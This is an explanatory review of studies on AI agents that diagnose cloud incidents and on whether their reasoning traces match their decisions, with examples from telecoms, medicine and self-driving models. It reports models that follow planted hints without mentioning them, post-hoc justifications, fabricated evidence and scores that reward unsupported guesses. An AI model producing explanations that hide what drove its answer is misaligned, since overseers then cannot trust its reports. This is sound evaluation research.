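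The researchers tried DiagGuard on two other sets of incidents, with six frameworks and two models. It raised accuracy in all 14 combinations they tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Both extremes come from a set of 57 incidents, where the smallest gain was 2 more correct answers and the largest took the weakest agent from 2 correct answers to 22. A test on 400 incidents, repeated five times, gives a steadier estimate of what a moderately good agent might gain. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, and the agent used about 80% more tokens. The Grounder alone added 4.5 points and the Verifier alone added 4.1.

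DiagGuard was better at getting agents to look for evidence than at helping them understand it. On the set of 57 incidents, the share of runs with an untested link fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. The share that misread which side of a call was at fault rose from 11.8% to 13.6%, but that change is small enough to be due to chance.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, found a similar limit with a different agent. They ran five models on the 335 incidents of OpenRCA, an earlier set of diagnostic tests, 1,675 runs in all. The models correctly gave the faulty component, the time and the reason in only 3.9% to 12.5% of incidents. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 types with help from Claude Opus 4.5, checking each classification themselves. The agent misinterpreted data in 71.2% of runs, skipped relevant components or measurements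 in 63.9%, and took a symptom for the cause in 39.9%.

They then changed the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 of the incidents, which came from a bank's systems. One version required a hypothesis for each category of measurement. The model looked at more kinds of data, including memory use, which it had previously ignored, but it misinterpreted data about as often as before. A second version described the common mistakes and told the model to avoid them. Neither version meaningfully improved the model's ability to find root causes.

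DiagGuard's gains show that added instructions can help, so Kim and colleagues' result is not a reason to avoid checklists. In both studies, though, agents told to search more widely still misread what they found. In the shop's case, a checklist may get the model to open the reporting job's log, but someone should still check what the model concludes from it.

Kim and colleagues blame the agent framework for the most common failures because all five models had high rates of them, but their experiment can't establish this, since every model used the same framework and faced the same difficult incidents. Lu and colleagues varied both the framework and the model. With the same Qwen model, accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 79.6% depending on the framework, and replacing the model in one of the best frameworks added another 10.8 points. An operator with a poor framework would probably gain more from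 replacing it than from buying a better model.

### Evidence found and then lost

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought*, studied how an agent uses the right evidence once it has it, by examining 100 incidents that a simple ReAct agent had diagnosed wrongly. In 57, the agent stopped too early and blamed something close to the symptom. In 35, its answer included the true cause but ranked it below others. In the remaining 8, the answer left out the true cause even though the trajectory contained explicit evidence for it.

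One incident shows how the right answer can drop down the list. A network fault was losing data on its way to one copy of a recommendation service. One request took 48.3 seconds in total. The calling service recorded a wait of 48.2 seconds for the recommendation service, which recorded only 2 milliseconds of work. A model has to compare those last two times to place the fault in the network between the services.

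The agent had both but still collected metrics and logs for all nine services involved in the request. The product catalogue service appeared eight times in the request trace, across three copies, and produced three times as many tool results as the faulty component. The product catalogue's records were normal, but the agent ranked that service first and the true cause seventh.

Zhang and colleagues think the amount of other material made the important comparison hard to notice. They also found that allowing more rounds of investigation steadily improved accuracy on the same incidents, so stopping early reduced accuracy. But more rounds also add text, which can obscure what the agent found earlier.

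Engineers deal with this by narrowing the search as they go. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 15 developers and reliability engineers and found that they follow a slow request down through the services it calls, widen the search to the machines those services run on, and use metrics and logs to separate causes from side effects. The researchers' system, RCLAgent, imitates the first of these steps by giving each operation in a request its own agent, which passes a short summary upwards. RCLAgent did better than the alternatives in their tests, but when Lu and colleagues ran a version of it on Train Ticket, it found the root cause in only 53.4% of incidents, far behind general-purpose agents that could investigate freely.

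### Bad reasoning or a mismatched trace?

Nearly all these findings concern bad reasoning. If a model blames the checkout service because the error message appeared in that service's log, and the trace gives that reason, the trace may be faithful. Misreading a metric, skipping a service or neglecting an alternative doesn't make a trace unfaithful either.

Fabricated evidence could come from a mistake or from post-hoc reasoning. A model that wrongly cites a full disk may have confused two components and then relied on that error, in which case the trace accurately reports a false belief. Or it may have already chosen the database as the cause and invented the full disk to support that answer. GPT-5 had to mark both as fabricated evidence, so the number of such cases doesn't show how many traces were unfaithful.

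The eight cases in Zhang and colleagues' study where the agent lost the true cause look more like a mismatch between trace and decision, because the answer ignored evidence that the agent had collected. But the model may have written down a bad reason for rejecting the true cause, in which case the reasoning was poor and the trace matched the decision. If the model changed its mind without explanation, the trace has a gap. The paper doesn't separate these two possibilities, so these cases include at most eight unfaithful traces among the 100 failures, which were chosen because the answer was wrong.

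Correct answers can raise the same question. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another test of diagnostic agents, describes three investigations in which the agent named the right component and root cause but scored zero on collecting the key evidence. Something else must have led it to the answer, perhaps a familiar pattern of symptoms. The trace is faithful if the agent describes its answer as an educated guess, but not if it presents the cause as the result of an investigation. A score for correct answers would not distinguish between these cases.

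The clearest mismatch between what a model says it will do and what it then does comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment with warnings. The model acknowledged the list of common mistakes in its reasoning trace and then made the same mistakes, so its stated plan was a poor guide to how it investigated. This doesn't show whether the trace gave the true reasons for the diagnosis, but an engineer should not be reassured when a trace begins with a promise to check every service.

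In the same agent, a trace could be faithful and still mislead because the work was split between two parts. The Controller chose what to investigate and gave instructions in ordinary language, and the Executor wrote and ran the code and sent back a summary. Suppose the Executor is told to count connection errors before 14:05, but its code counts errors from the whole day. The Controller's trace may correctly report the number it relied on, but the diagnosis isn't grounded, because that number covers the wrong period.

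For three of the five models, the code did not match the instruction in 20% to 26% of steps. When Kim and colleagues let the Controller see the code and its full output, communication failures fell by about 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 14 for GPT-5 mini. Correct diagnoses rose only from 0 to 2 of 41 incidents for GPT-5 mini and from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An engineer could not have found these communication failures by reading only the Controller's reasoning, so she also needs the queries and their raw results.

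Riddell and colleagues had two opportunities to measure mismatches more directly. They told GPT-5 to check for cases where a model's written answer differed from the one it submitted in a fixed format, but the paper does not report how often this happened. They also reran the incidents with one type of telemetry withheld. Without metrics, most models became worse at finding the faulty component, typically by 7 to 15 points. Without request traces, they often became more accurate, apparently because the alerts from those traces were numerous and distracting. The researchers reported only these changes in accuracy, but from the same runs they could also have counted how often a model kept its diagnosis after losing a request trace that its reasoning had called decisive.

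## How are diagnostic traces scored, and what do the scores prove?

Most tests of diagnostic agents compare the final answer with the known cause without assessing how the agent reached it. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), the set of 335 failures that Kim and colleagues used, works this way, with over 68 GB of telemetry from three business systems. Each question asks for one or more of the failure's component, start time and reason, and an answer is fully correct if it gets every requested field right. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, examined a group of 78 cases and found that 33 required only one field and 6 required all three.

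Scores on OpenRCA have risen quickly. In January 2025, Microsoft's own agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 11.3% of cases fully correct. Gopal and Krishnan cite RCAFlow, a 2026 system that scored 34% to 47% across OpenRCA's three systems with written troubleshooting knowledge, and 10% to 16% without it. The rise could come from better investigation or better guessing.

Guessing can often find the faulty component when it also looks the most unusual. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) criticises earlier test sets because simple correlation is enough to find the root cause. Gopal and Krishnan tested a simple rule on 70 OpenRCA failures, ranking components by the largest deviation in any of their measurements. When the researchers specified which kind of metric to use, the rule placed the faulty component in its top three in 64% of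 cases, compared with 35% by chance. It also beat four methods designed to infer causes. Without that help, its score was 14%, about the same as chance.

### Restating the symptom

Some tests have the model describe the cause in its own words, then measure how closely its text resembles the engineers' account. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) did this with 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. Eight models read the title and a summary of each incident, from which the researchers had removed anything that gave away the cause.

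One of their measures, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $c$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$, a common form of the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

Suppose the shop's engineers wrote, "The checkout was slow because a reporting job used every database connection." One model's answer is, "The checkout was slow because a network fault blocked every database connection." Each sentence has 12 words and they share nine in the same order, so this wrong answer scores 0.75. Another model's answer, "A reporting job exhausted the connection pool," is correct but scores 0.42 because it shares only four words in the same order with the engineers' account.

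Tran and colleagues say this happens so often because engineers tend to describe a root cause as "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The summary given to the model already describes A, so the model can repeat A, get B wrong and still score well. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support cases because someone had changed the settings of a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model attributed the problem to a failure in the file upload function, "likely" caused by a backend service, an interface or a database. This answer scored highly even though it mostly restated the problem.

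The researchers also checked 375 predicted causes from three of the models by hand and judged 99 (26.4%) correct. Only 7 of the 99 matched the engineers' account precisely. On the full dataset, the same three models scored 79 to 82 out of 100 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. Someone who saw only those scores could easily think the models were right most of the time.

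These models had no telemetry, so the 26.4% is a poor estimate of how an agent with tools would do. A summary about failed uploads, for example, contains nothing to indicate that a load balancer is the cause. But the scoring problem would remain even with better evidence, because a fluent account of the symptom would still earn much of the credit.

### Following a fault forwards

To score the route to an answer, researchers need to know how the fault really spread. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use faults deliberately injected into test systems. They know where each fault began, so they can trace its effects forwards from cause to symptom.

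For example, if someone had deliberately slowed the shop's payment database, the researchers could check whether its responses took longer than in a healthy period, then whether the payment service slowed down, and then whether the checkout did. An engineer working backwards from the slow checkout might suspect a backup that happened to start at the same time, but the researchers have no reason to include it because they work forwards from the known fault.

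Fang and colleagues tested 11 leading models on 500 failures. These are the averages across the models:

| What the diagnosis had to contain | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right set of root-cause services | 20.7% |
| At least one correct root-cause service | 76.0% |
| At least one correct service, with a verified path from it to the symptom | 61.5% |

The paper's abstract states all three figures as shares of cases. The agents therefore named a correct service without a verified path in 14.5% of cases, or about 19% of the cases where they named a correct service. Misreading 61.5% as a share of those correct answers would make these ungrounded diagnoses seem twice as common.

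The gap between 20.7% and 76.0% is much larger, but it may have nothing to do with evidence. Some failures have two root causes. *OpenRCA2 v1* (2026), a snapshot of the dataset that predates the paper, includes a failure in a hotel-booking system that began in two services at once. An agent that names only one of the two, or names both and adds a third, does not have the exact set. Naming extra services also makes it easier to include a correct one, so 76.0% is a generous measure of success.

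A verified path is better evidence of understanding than a component's name, but an agent can still guess the path. In the snapshot, half of the failures have a longest path of three services or fewer. An agent that blames the payment database could fill in the payment service from a map of the system, without looking at any slow requests. Lu and colleagues found that agents often claimed links they had not checked. Such a claim still counts as grounded if it is true, because the researchers have verified the link even though the agent hasn't.

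*DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that diagnose faults in data pipelines, checks whether the stated cause rests on material the agent inspected. Such a check would help with cases like the three in *Cloud-OpsBench* where Wang and Yu (2026) found correct diagnoses without any of the key evidence, but it would not show that the agent used what it had inspected.

Injected faults are also simpler than many real ones. The snapshot excludes failures that spread in a loop, and so does *ops-lite*, a similar set of 500 failures selected from 1,464. Real overloads often involve such loops. For instance, when a database slows down, services may retry their requests and slow it further.

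An injected fault can leave evidence of the experiment. On *ITBench-AA*, a set of 59 incidents, models that investigate for too long tend to name the mechanism that injected the fault. The scoring counts this as an error, although that mechanism did cause the failure.

### Ninety points without evidence

Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) award points for evidence directly in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*. They built two datasets. AIOps2025 has 400 injected failures in the mock shop Online Boutique and the databases behind it, and RCA100 has 103 failures in another demonstration shop. For each failure, software suggested relevant evidence, three engineers independently reviewed the suggestions, and a senior engineer settled disagreements.

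An agent's score on AIOps2025 has four parts:

$$\text{Score} = 100\,(0.4L + 0.4T + 0.1E + 0.1B)$$

Here $L$ is the share of cases in which the agent names exactly the right component, $T$ measures how well its stated reasons match the true types of fault, and $E$ is the share of the expected evidence that its traces mention. The last part, $B$, rewards brevity. If the traces with the right component have an average of $n$ steps, then

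$$B = \min\left(1,\; e^{-(n-5)/5}\right)$$

Traces of up to five steps on average get full marks for brevity, and longer ones lose marks quickly.

In one case, the researchers overloaded the processors of the shop's email service for 21 minutes. To earn credit for location, the agent has to name "emailservice". Naming "emailservice-0", which is only one copy of the service, earns nothing. Any of five phrases, such as "CPU overload", earns full credit for the fault type if it appears in the first 20 words of the stated reason. The expected evidence is the number of processes, the response time and the processor use.

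Suppose an agent correctly answers "emailservice" and "CPU overload", and its one-step trace mentions none of that evidence. It earns 40 points for location, 40 for the fault type, none for evidence and 10 for brevity, for a total of 90. Since the formula combines results from a whole run, the scores below assume that every case in the run goes the same way, with the right component and fault type:

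| Steps in the trace | Expected evidence mentioned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 90.0 |
| 5 | All | 100.0 |
| 10 | All | 93.7 |
| 10 | One third | 87.0 |
| 15 | All | 91.4 |

A 15-step investigation that finds everything scores only 1.4 points more than an unsupported guess. An agent that takes ten steps and mentions a third of the evidence scores less than the guess. Cai and colleagues included brevity in the score to stop agents from padding their traces with every available metric, and they gave most of the weight to the location and fault type because engineers act on those. This is a reasonable way to rank competition entries, but a trace can score 90 without containing any relevant evidence, so judging the reasoning requires looking at $E$ separately.

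The formula also ignores the order in which an agent works. One agent might read the three measurements and infer that the processors are overloaded. Another might guess this from the wording of the incident description, then look up the same measurements to fill in its trace. If both mention all three in five steps, both score 100, although the second agent's trace is post-hoc reasoning. An agent might also get credit for a measurement it never looked at, because the score for metrics depends on matching the name, not the value.

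RCA100 is stricter. Its labels describe a chain of three or four steps from cause to effect, and nearly all of the 661 pieces of expected evidence include a number that the agent has to match. In one case, errors spread from the payment service to the checkout and then to the operation that places orders, with at least 882 errors expected at each step. The reasoning is worth 30 points out of 100, so an agent can earn 70 without it by naming the correct component and fault type. The score still doesn't depend on whether the agent found the evidence before or after it reached its conclusion.

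Good work can also score too low on either dataset. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may reach the right cause by a valid route that the engineers didn't label, and so get too little credit. A low evidence score may therefore mean that the agent investigated differently from the engineers.

### Working backwards from the known cause

When an agent gets the answer wrong, it may have reasoned badly, or the telemetry may not have been clear enough. Gopal and Krishnan tried to distinguish these causes on 70 failures from OpenRCA. Their software picked out the unusual measurements, and an agent using GPT-5.2 made a diagnosis from them. A second agent, using the same model, received the correct answer, the first agent's trace and the telemetry, and tried to build a chain of evidence leading to that answer.

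If the necessary evidence was available, the second agent classified the error as a reasoning gap. If it could not find such evidence, it classified the error as data ambiguity. It did this separately for each part of the diagnosis:

| Part of the diagnosis | Correct | Reasoning gap | Data ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

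By this count, 120 of the 130 errors came from reasoning. In one of the failures, a shipping service was reading large amounts of data from disk, starting with 2,410 MB in a single measurement. The agent noted "very large fs reads" (fs stands for file system) in its trace but gave no figure. It then dismissed the shipping service and blamed the checkout service, because the checkout service's trouble had started earlier. It recorded only 15.5 MB of reads for the checkout service.

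Two site reliability engineers checked 30 of the classifications. Cohen's kappa was 0.70 and 0.92 between each engineer and the second agent, and 0.63 between the two engineers. These figures are rough because the sample is so small, and the engineers had also seen the correct answers.

The audit's main weakness is that the second agent knows the answer before it looks for evidence. It can build a convincing chain from evidence that fits another cause equally well, much as a model does when it justifies an answer it has already chosen. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge this and treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum. The true share of errors due to reasoning could be well below 120 in 130.

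A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that the agent had often missed something useful. The researchers turned the audit reports into written rules about what each type of fault looks like and gave them to the agent for 78 failures in a sister system, without changing the method for extracting evidence. Fully correct answers rose from 11 to 28, with 19 diagnoses corrected and 2 made worse. Many of the original mistakes therefore did not come from missing telemetry. "Reasoning gap" may still be a misleading name for them, since the agent seems to have lacked knowledge of the faults rather than the ability to reason about them.

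Hand-written rules had a similar effect on the shipping case. One required sustained disk reads above 100 MB before the agent could diagnose that type of fault. With the rule, the agent wrote down the figures for both services, compared them and chose the right service.

### What grounding scores leave out

OpenRCA 2.0, AIOps2025 and RCA100 measure grounding by comparing a diagnosis with the telemetry or with labels based on it. Lu and colleagues' Node F1 and Edge F1 do the same. A model that took its diagnosis from the ticket's title can therefore get full marks if the title was right, even if its trace never mentions the title.

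Grounding is still worth measuring. *JustDiag!* (2026) treats diagnostic records as evidence that helps operators decide whether to trust a diagnosis, contest it or keep investigating. An engineer about to restart the payment database needs to know that the connection errors are real, regardless of how the model came to mention them.

A literature search up to December 2026 found no study that plants a hint in an incident, or alters its telemetry, and then checks whether the trace mentions the effect. Khanzadeh edited an agent's reasoning steps and reran the agent, but on general questions rather than incidents. Riddell and colleagues withheld whole types of telemetry and reported only how accuracy changed.

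Gopal and Krishnan came close with an experiment on their agent's instructions. The original prompt told the agent to favour the component whose trouble started first, and in the shipping case the agent's trace included this as the reason for rejecting the right answer. When they deleted only that instruction for the 78 failures in the sister system, fully correct answers rose from 11 to 19. The instruction therefore probably affected the diagnoses, which is consistent with the reason given in the shipping trace. But they ran this version only once and did not check whether the agent had cited the order of events in the traces behind the changed answers.

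The existing datasets would make a proper test fairly easy. *OpenRCA2 v1*, for example, includes logs from a healthy period alongside those from each failure. Suppose an agent blames a database, and its reasoning trace cites connection errors in the database's log as decisive. Researchers could replace that log with a healthy one and run the agent several more times. If it blamed the database as often as before, the errors were probably not decisive. The agent might still have a good reason for its answer, since the request traces would show long waits at the database, but then its original reasoning trace should have mentioned those waits too.

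For a hint test, the researchers could add a line to the incident description suggesting that a particular service is at fault. These datasets record where each fault spread, so they could choose a service that the fault never reached. The fault itself would then give the agent no reason to blame that service.

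## What have tests in telecoms, medicine and driving found?

Researchers in medicine have run hint tests on diagnostic questions. Those in telecoms and driving have tested related properties, such as whether a model's stated reasons match the data or its own actions.

### Telecoms: a reward for the right cause

When downloads are slow in part of a mobile network, the operator can send a car around the area to record the signal and download speed second by second. An engineer then has to decide which setting to change, so she wants an explanation that leads from the measurements to that setting.

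*Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025) introduces TeleLogs, a set of simulated drive tests in which the download speed falls below 600 megabits per second. A language model has to choose one of eight causes, such as a car going faster than 40 km/h or an antenna that points too far towards the ground.

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models in two stages. First, two existing reasoning models diagnosed the training cases. When they reached the known cause, another model rewrote their reasoning as a short report with fixed headings, and the Qwen2.5 models learned to imitate these reports. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

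$$R(\tau, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma(\tau) = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is everything the model writes, $\sigma$ extracts the number of the cause the model chose, and $c$ is the number of the true cause. Like any reward for final answers alone, this one discourages a misread measurement only if the mistake leads the model to choose the wrong cause.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, named the right cause in 95.86% of attempts, up from 18.85% before training. It still scored 93.23% when the researchers renumbered the causes and reordered the tables. The smallest model fell from 87.56% to 75.90%, so some of its success had depended on numbering and order. Sana and colleagues conclude that the models learned robust causal reasoning. Their test rules out shortcuts based on numbering and order, but the models could still have relied on a measurement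 that gave away the cause.

The researchers publish one trace, and it contains errors that this reward would not penalise. The test phone's download speed collapsed while it was connected to one cell (the area an antenna serves) and recovered after it switched to another. The trace correctly rules out several causes, noting for instance that the car never exceeded 34 km/h. It concludes that the phone should have switched earlier, because the phone was in a "weak coverage area" of a cell with less capacity. But the trace omits two measurements: the first cell's signal was about as strong as the second's was after the switch, and the first cell had delivered 600 Mbps one second before the collapse. The chosen cause may still be right, in which case the trace would earn the full reward.

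### Telecoms: tying each step to the data

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent unsupported explanations by training a model to check the evidence in a fixed order. Their method sorts the data under standard headings. The model then checks four possible causes, writing "true" to identify the cause or "false" to rule it out: the car was too fast, the cell gave the phone too little capacity, the phone switched cells too often, or the phone was too far from the antenna.

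If the eight causes are equally likely, the average number left after $k$ checks is

$$\frac{k}{8}\cdot 1 + \frac{8-k}{8}\,(8-k)$$

The first term covers the cases where a check has already found the cause, and the second covers those where $8-k$ causes remain. After all four checks, the average is 2.5.

A model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 94.2% accuracy on TeleLogs with this method, and 64.7% on TelecomTS, a dataset recorded on a laboratory network. On TeleLogs, training on the sorted data without the checks and explanations gave 25.6%, and training on the raw data gave 0.7%. Guessing would give about 12.5%, so the model trained on raw data was probably failing to give usable answers, which makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

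The model's written checks agreed almost perfectly with the measurements, so they were grounded, but it is less clear whether they led to the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues generated the training explanations automatically from the known cause, the results of the checks and a set of templates, so each explanation started from the answer. In their published example, all four checks are false, which leaves three of that case's seven possible causes. The explanation attributes the fault to the antenna's angle but gives no reason to reject the other two, interference and a faster neighbouring cell.

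In a step-editing test, the researchers could change the speed check from "false" to "true" and see whether the model then blames the car's speed. They measured only whether the checks were correct, and left tests on real operators' incidents for future work.

### Medicine: hiding the evidence a model cites

Doctors want to know which findings support a diagnosis so they can judge whether it fits the patient. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed methods for scoring models' clinical reasoning and found that, of six aspects, these methods covered faithfulness least well. They identified only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing reasoning steps and checking the effect on the answer.

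That study is *Faithful or Just Plausible?* by Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026). They gave 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to explain its answer in up to five steps and support each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced the quoted text in the question with "[REDACTED]", one quotation at a time, and asked the model again. This changed the answer for only 10% to 12% of the steps.

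The low figure doesn't show that the other steps were unfaithful, because the question may contain the same information twice. In one case, a model cites a baby's "recurrent bacterial infections" as a sign of an immune disorder. After the researchers hide those words, the model can still learn from the next sentence of the question that the baby has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. The answer would therefore stay the same even if the explanation were faithful.

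Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing evidence improved answers more often than it harmed them, which they see as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. Their figures do not support this. They compare the share of removals that corrected a wrong answer with the share that spoiled a right one, but the models had given far fewer wrong answers. Multiplying each share by the number of questions it applies to gives a different picture:

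| Model | Right answers before | Right answers spoiled by an average removal | Wrong answers corrected by an average removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% of 92, or about 4.6 | 31% of 8, or about 2.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% of 86, or about 9.5 | 14% of 14, or about 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% of 89, or about 8.0 | 22% of 11, or about 2.4 |

For all three models, removing the cited evidence did more harm than good. At least some of that evidence therefore mattered.

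The hint test gave clearer results. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of its 100 explanations, and the automatic search found no mention in any of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. Claude followed the hint just as often when it mentioned it as when it didn't, and it never mentioned a correct hint.

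The test examined explanations of two to four sentences that the prompt had requested, rather than the models' raw traces, which might have mentioned the hint more often. The hint also stated the answer outright, which is more obvious than anything in a real patient's notes. A subtler cue had almost no effect. When the correct answer to every worked example was B, the models wrongly chose B in at most 2% of cases.

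Five doctors and ten laypeople also rated the models' replies to questions patients had posted online. The doctors saw clear differences between the models, but the laypeople rated all three about equally. A patient's trust in an explanation may therefore be weak evidence of its quality.

### When should the diagnosis change?

Editing a case is useful only if someone knows what effect the edit should have. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, changing details such as the severity of a condition or the patient's age. In a question about preventing "acute mountain sickness", for example, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer as before.

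Across the 11 models whose traces the researchers could read, the trace didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such edits to the questions. The researchers call the reasoning decorative, but two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A trace can reasonably leave out a detail that makes no difference. The mountain sickness trace, however, is a real failure because it misstates the question.

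A low rate on this measure does not guarantee quality either. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, at 26%, but it was also the least accurate model, with 24% of its original answers correct, and it often changed its answers after edits.

Two other tests give stronger evidence that these models didn't need their traces. Corrupting the traces didn't change the models' accuracy, and the models were no more accurate when asked to reason step by step than when asked for the answer directly. But in the corruption test the models could still see the intact question, so some may have noticed the corruption and worked out the answer again.

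Jiang and colleagues warn that a changed diagnosis is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model diagnoses myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, and cites the patient's drooping eyelids. If deleting that finding from the notes changes the diagnosis, the finding probably mattered. But the notes may also mention that the patient's mother had the disease. If deleting that detail would change the diagnosis too, and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete. The diagnosis might also have changed because the edit made the case read strangely, or because the model's answers vary from run to run.

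*Walk the Talk?* (2025) ran a fuller test on 30 MedQA questions, comparing how much every important finding affected the answer with how often the explanations cited it. A higher score means a closer match. GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50, and those of the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. The uncertainty is large because there were so few questions, and the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 ran from 0.18 to 0.77.

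### Evidence in one case, bias in another

Even when researchers know that a detail affected the answer, they still have to decide whether it should have. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, studied this by showing five open-weight models different combinations of a patient's findings. For each combination, they measured the margin $v$, which is the log probability of a diagnosis minus that of its closest rival. They could then calculate how much two findings, A and B, add together beyond their separate effects:

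$$I(A,B) = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the margin when none of the tested findings are shown. Suppose it is 0, and the margin is 1 with a rash alone, 1 with joint pain alone and 5 with both. The interaction is then 3.

A large interaction isn't necessarily a mistake. Skin findings are proper evidence for lupus, a disease that can affect the skin and joints, and removing them reduced the margin for lupus by 7.5 in one case. They are irrelevant to an inguinal hernia, a bulge in the groin, but they also interacted strongly with the pain findings in a hernia case, where removing the skin findings made the model more confident of the correct diagnosis. A rule against using skin findings would therefore help with the hernia case but make the lupus diagnosis less secure.

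A detail can also be relevant but carry too much weight. In one myasthenia gravis case, removing the family history of the disease lowered Qwen2.5-7B's margin by 9.5 but didn't change its diagnosis. The same edit lowered BioMistral-7B's margin by 6.1 and changed its top diagnosis. A family history is a legitimate reason to suspect the disease, but the name of a disease in the notes can make a model favour it far more than a doctor would think justified. Similarly, a ticket that mentions last week's database failure gives the shop's engineer a good reason to check the database, but not to skip the other checks.

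Five medically trained reviewers examined 130 interactions without knowing which model they came from. They judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid ones were among 20 that software had flagged because an absent finding seemed to support a diagnosis. In one, "no recent travel" made an asthma attack seem more likely. The reviewers judged the other nine flagged interactions valid, so the software couldn't replace their judgment. Because Liao and colleagues chose the sample to include many suspicious cases, 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how often models misuse evidence. They found what influenced the models' answers but didn't test whether the models' written explanations reported it.

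Age, sex and ethnicity raise the same difficulty. Xu and colleagues assume that a faithful trace should reflect a change to a patient's age or sex, because both can affect a diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) adds sex and ethnicity to a case as details that should make no difference, and counts changed answers as a warning sign. Either assumption can be right, depending on the disease.

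The researchers had six models answer 150 MedQA questions with and without an opening phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The paper reports that 1,097 of 5,400 answers changed, or 20.3%. Each model had the same number of comparisons, so the average of the models' individual rates should match that figure, but the rates in the paper average 36%. The overall rate is therefore uncertain. Some of the added phrases also contradicted the case. One question introduced a 45-year-old man and then described a 25-year-old woman. The models' answers also varied somewhat at random, and the researchers did not subtract the changes that would have occurred without an added phrase.

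Purkayastha and colleagues also asked each model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different option correct. In a successful example, MedGemma 27B doubled a patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubled the right dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. One model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but succeeded in 10% of its attempts to change a case.

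The researchers call this counterfactual fragility. A model that cannot identify what would change its answer is of limited help to a doctor waiting for another test result. The 25.3% probably understates what the models can do, because the target was the first option the model had not chosen, and some options may be impossible to make correct with a small change. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, rated most of the changes for realism, including many of its own, and no clinician checked them. The researchers do not present the results as a measure of faithfulness.

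### Driving: stated reasons and planned paths

People want to know what a self-driving car reacted to and what it intended to do. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) tested Alpamayo-R1-10B, an NVIDIA model that takes in camera video, writes a short reasoning trace and plans a path. A separate part of the model produces the path, so the design doesn't guarantee that the path will match the trace. The researchers ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded clips, changing only the random seed, which controls chance variation in the output.

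They compared the road users named in each trace, $E$, with those in the clip's labels, $E^*$. In simplified form, the score is

$$\frac{|E \cap E^*|}{|E \cup E^*|}$$

The average was 35.3%. The study combined this with a score of 49.6% for whether the path matched the action in the trace to get its main result, 42.5% fidelity.

The score for road users is a poor guide to faithfulness, because it penalises traces that mention only what mattered. Suppose the labels list a car ahead, a pedestrian and crossing traffic, and the model brakes only because of the car ahead. A trace that gives only that reason scores one third. The study also reports missed pedestrians in 94 runs, a third of those with usable labels. Its definition covers anyone within 30 metres in front of or behind the model's car and 15 metres to either side, so it may include people on the pavement behind the car. Some of the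 omissions may still have been dangerous, but the count doesn't show how many.

Comparing the trace with the planned path is more useful. When a trace included a statement that the car would stop, 37.9% of the planned paths did not end in a stop. The mismatch rate was 31% for statements about slowing down and zero for statements about keeping to a lane. The test counted a path as ending in a stop only if the car was almost stationary by then, so some of the cars counted as not stopping may have been braking.

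Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of each one. In 221 of 265 runs (83.4%), both the trace and the path changed, which the researchers count as faithful. In 38 runs (14.3%), only the path changed. They call these silent failures, because someone monitoring the trace would not notice that the car was behaving differently.

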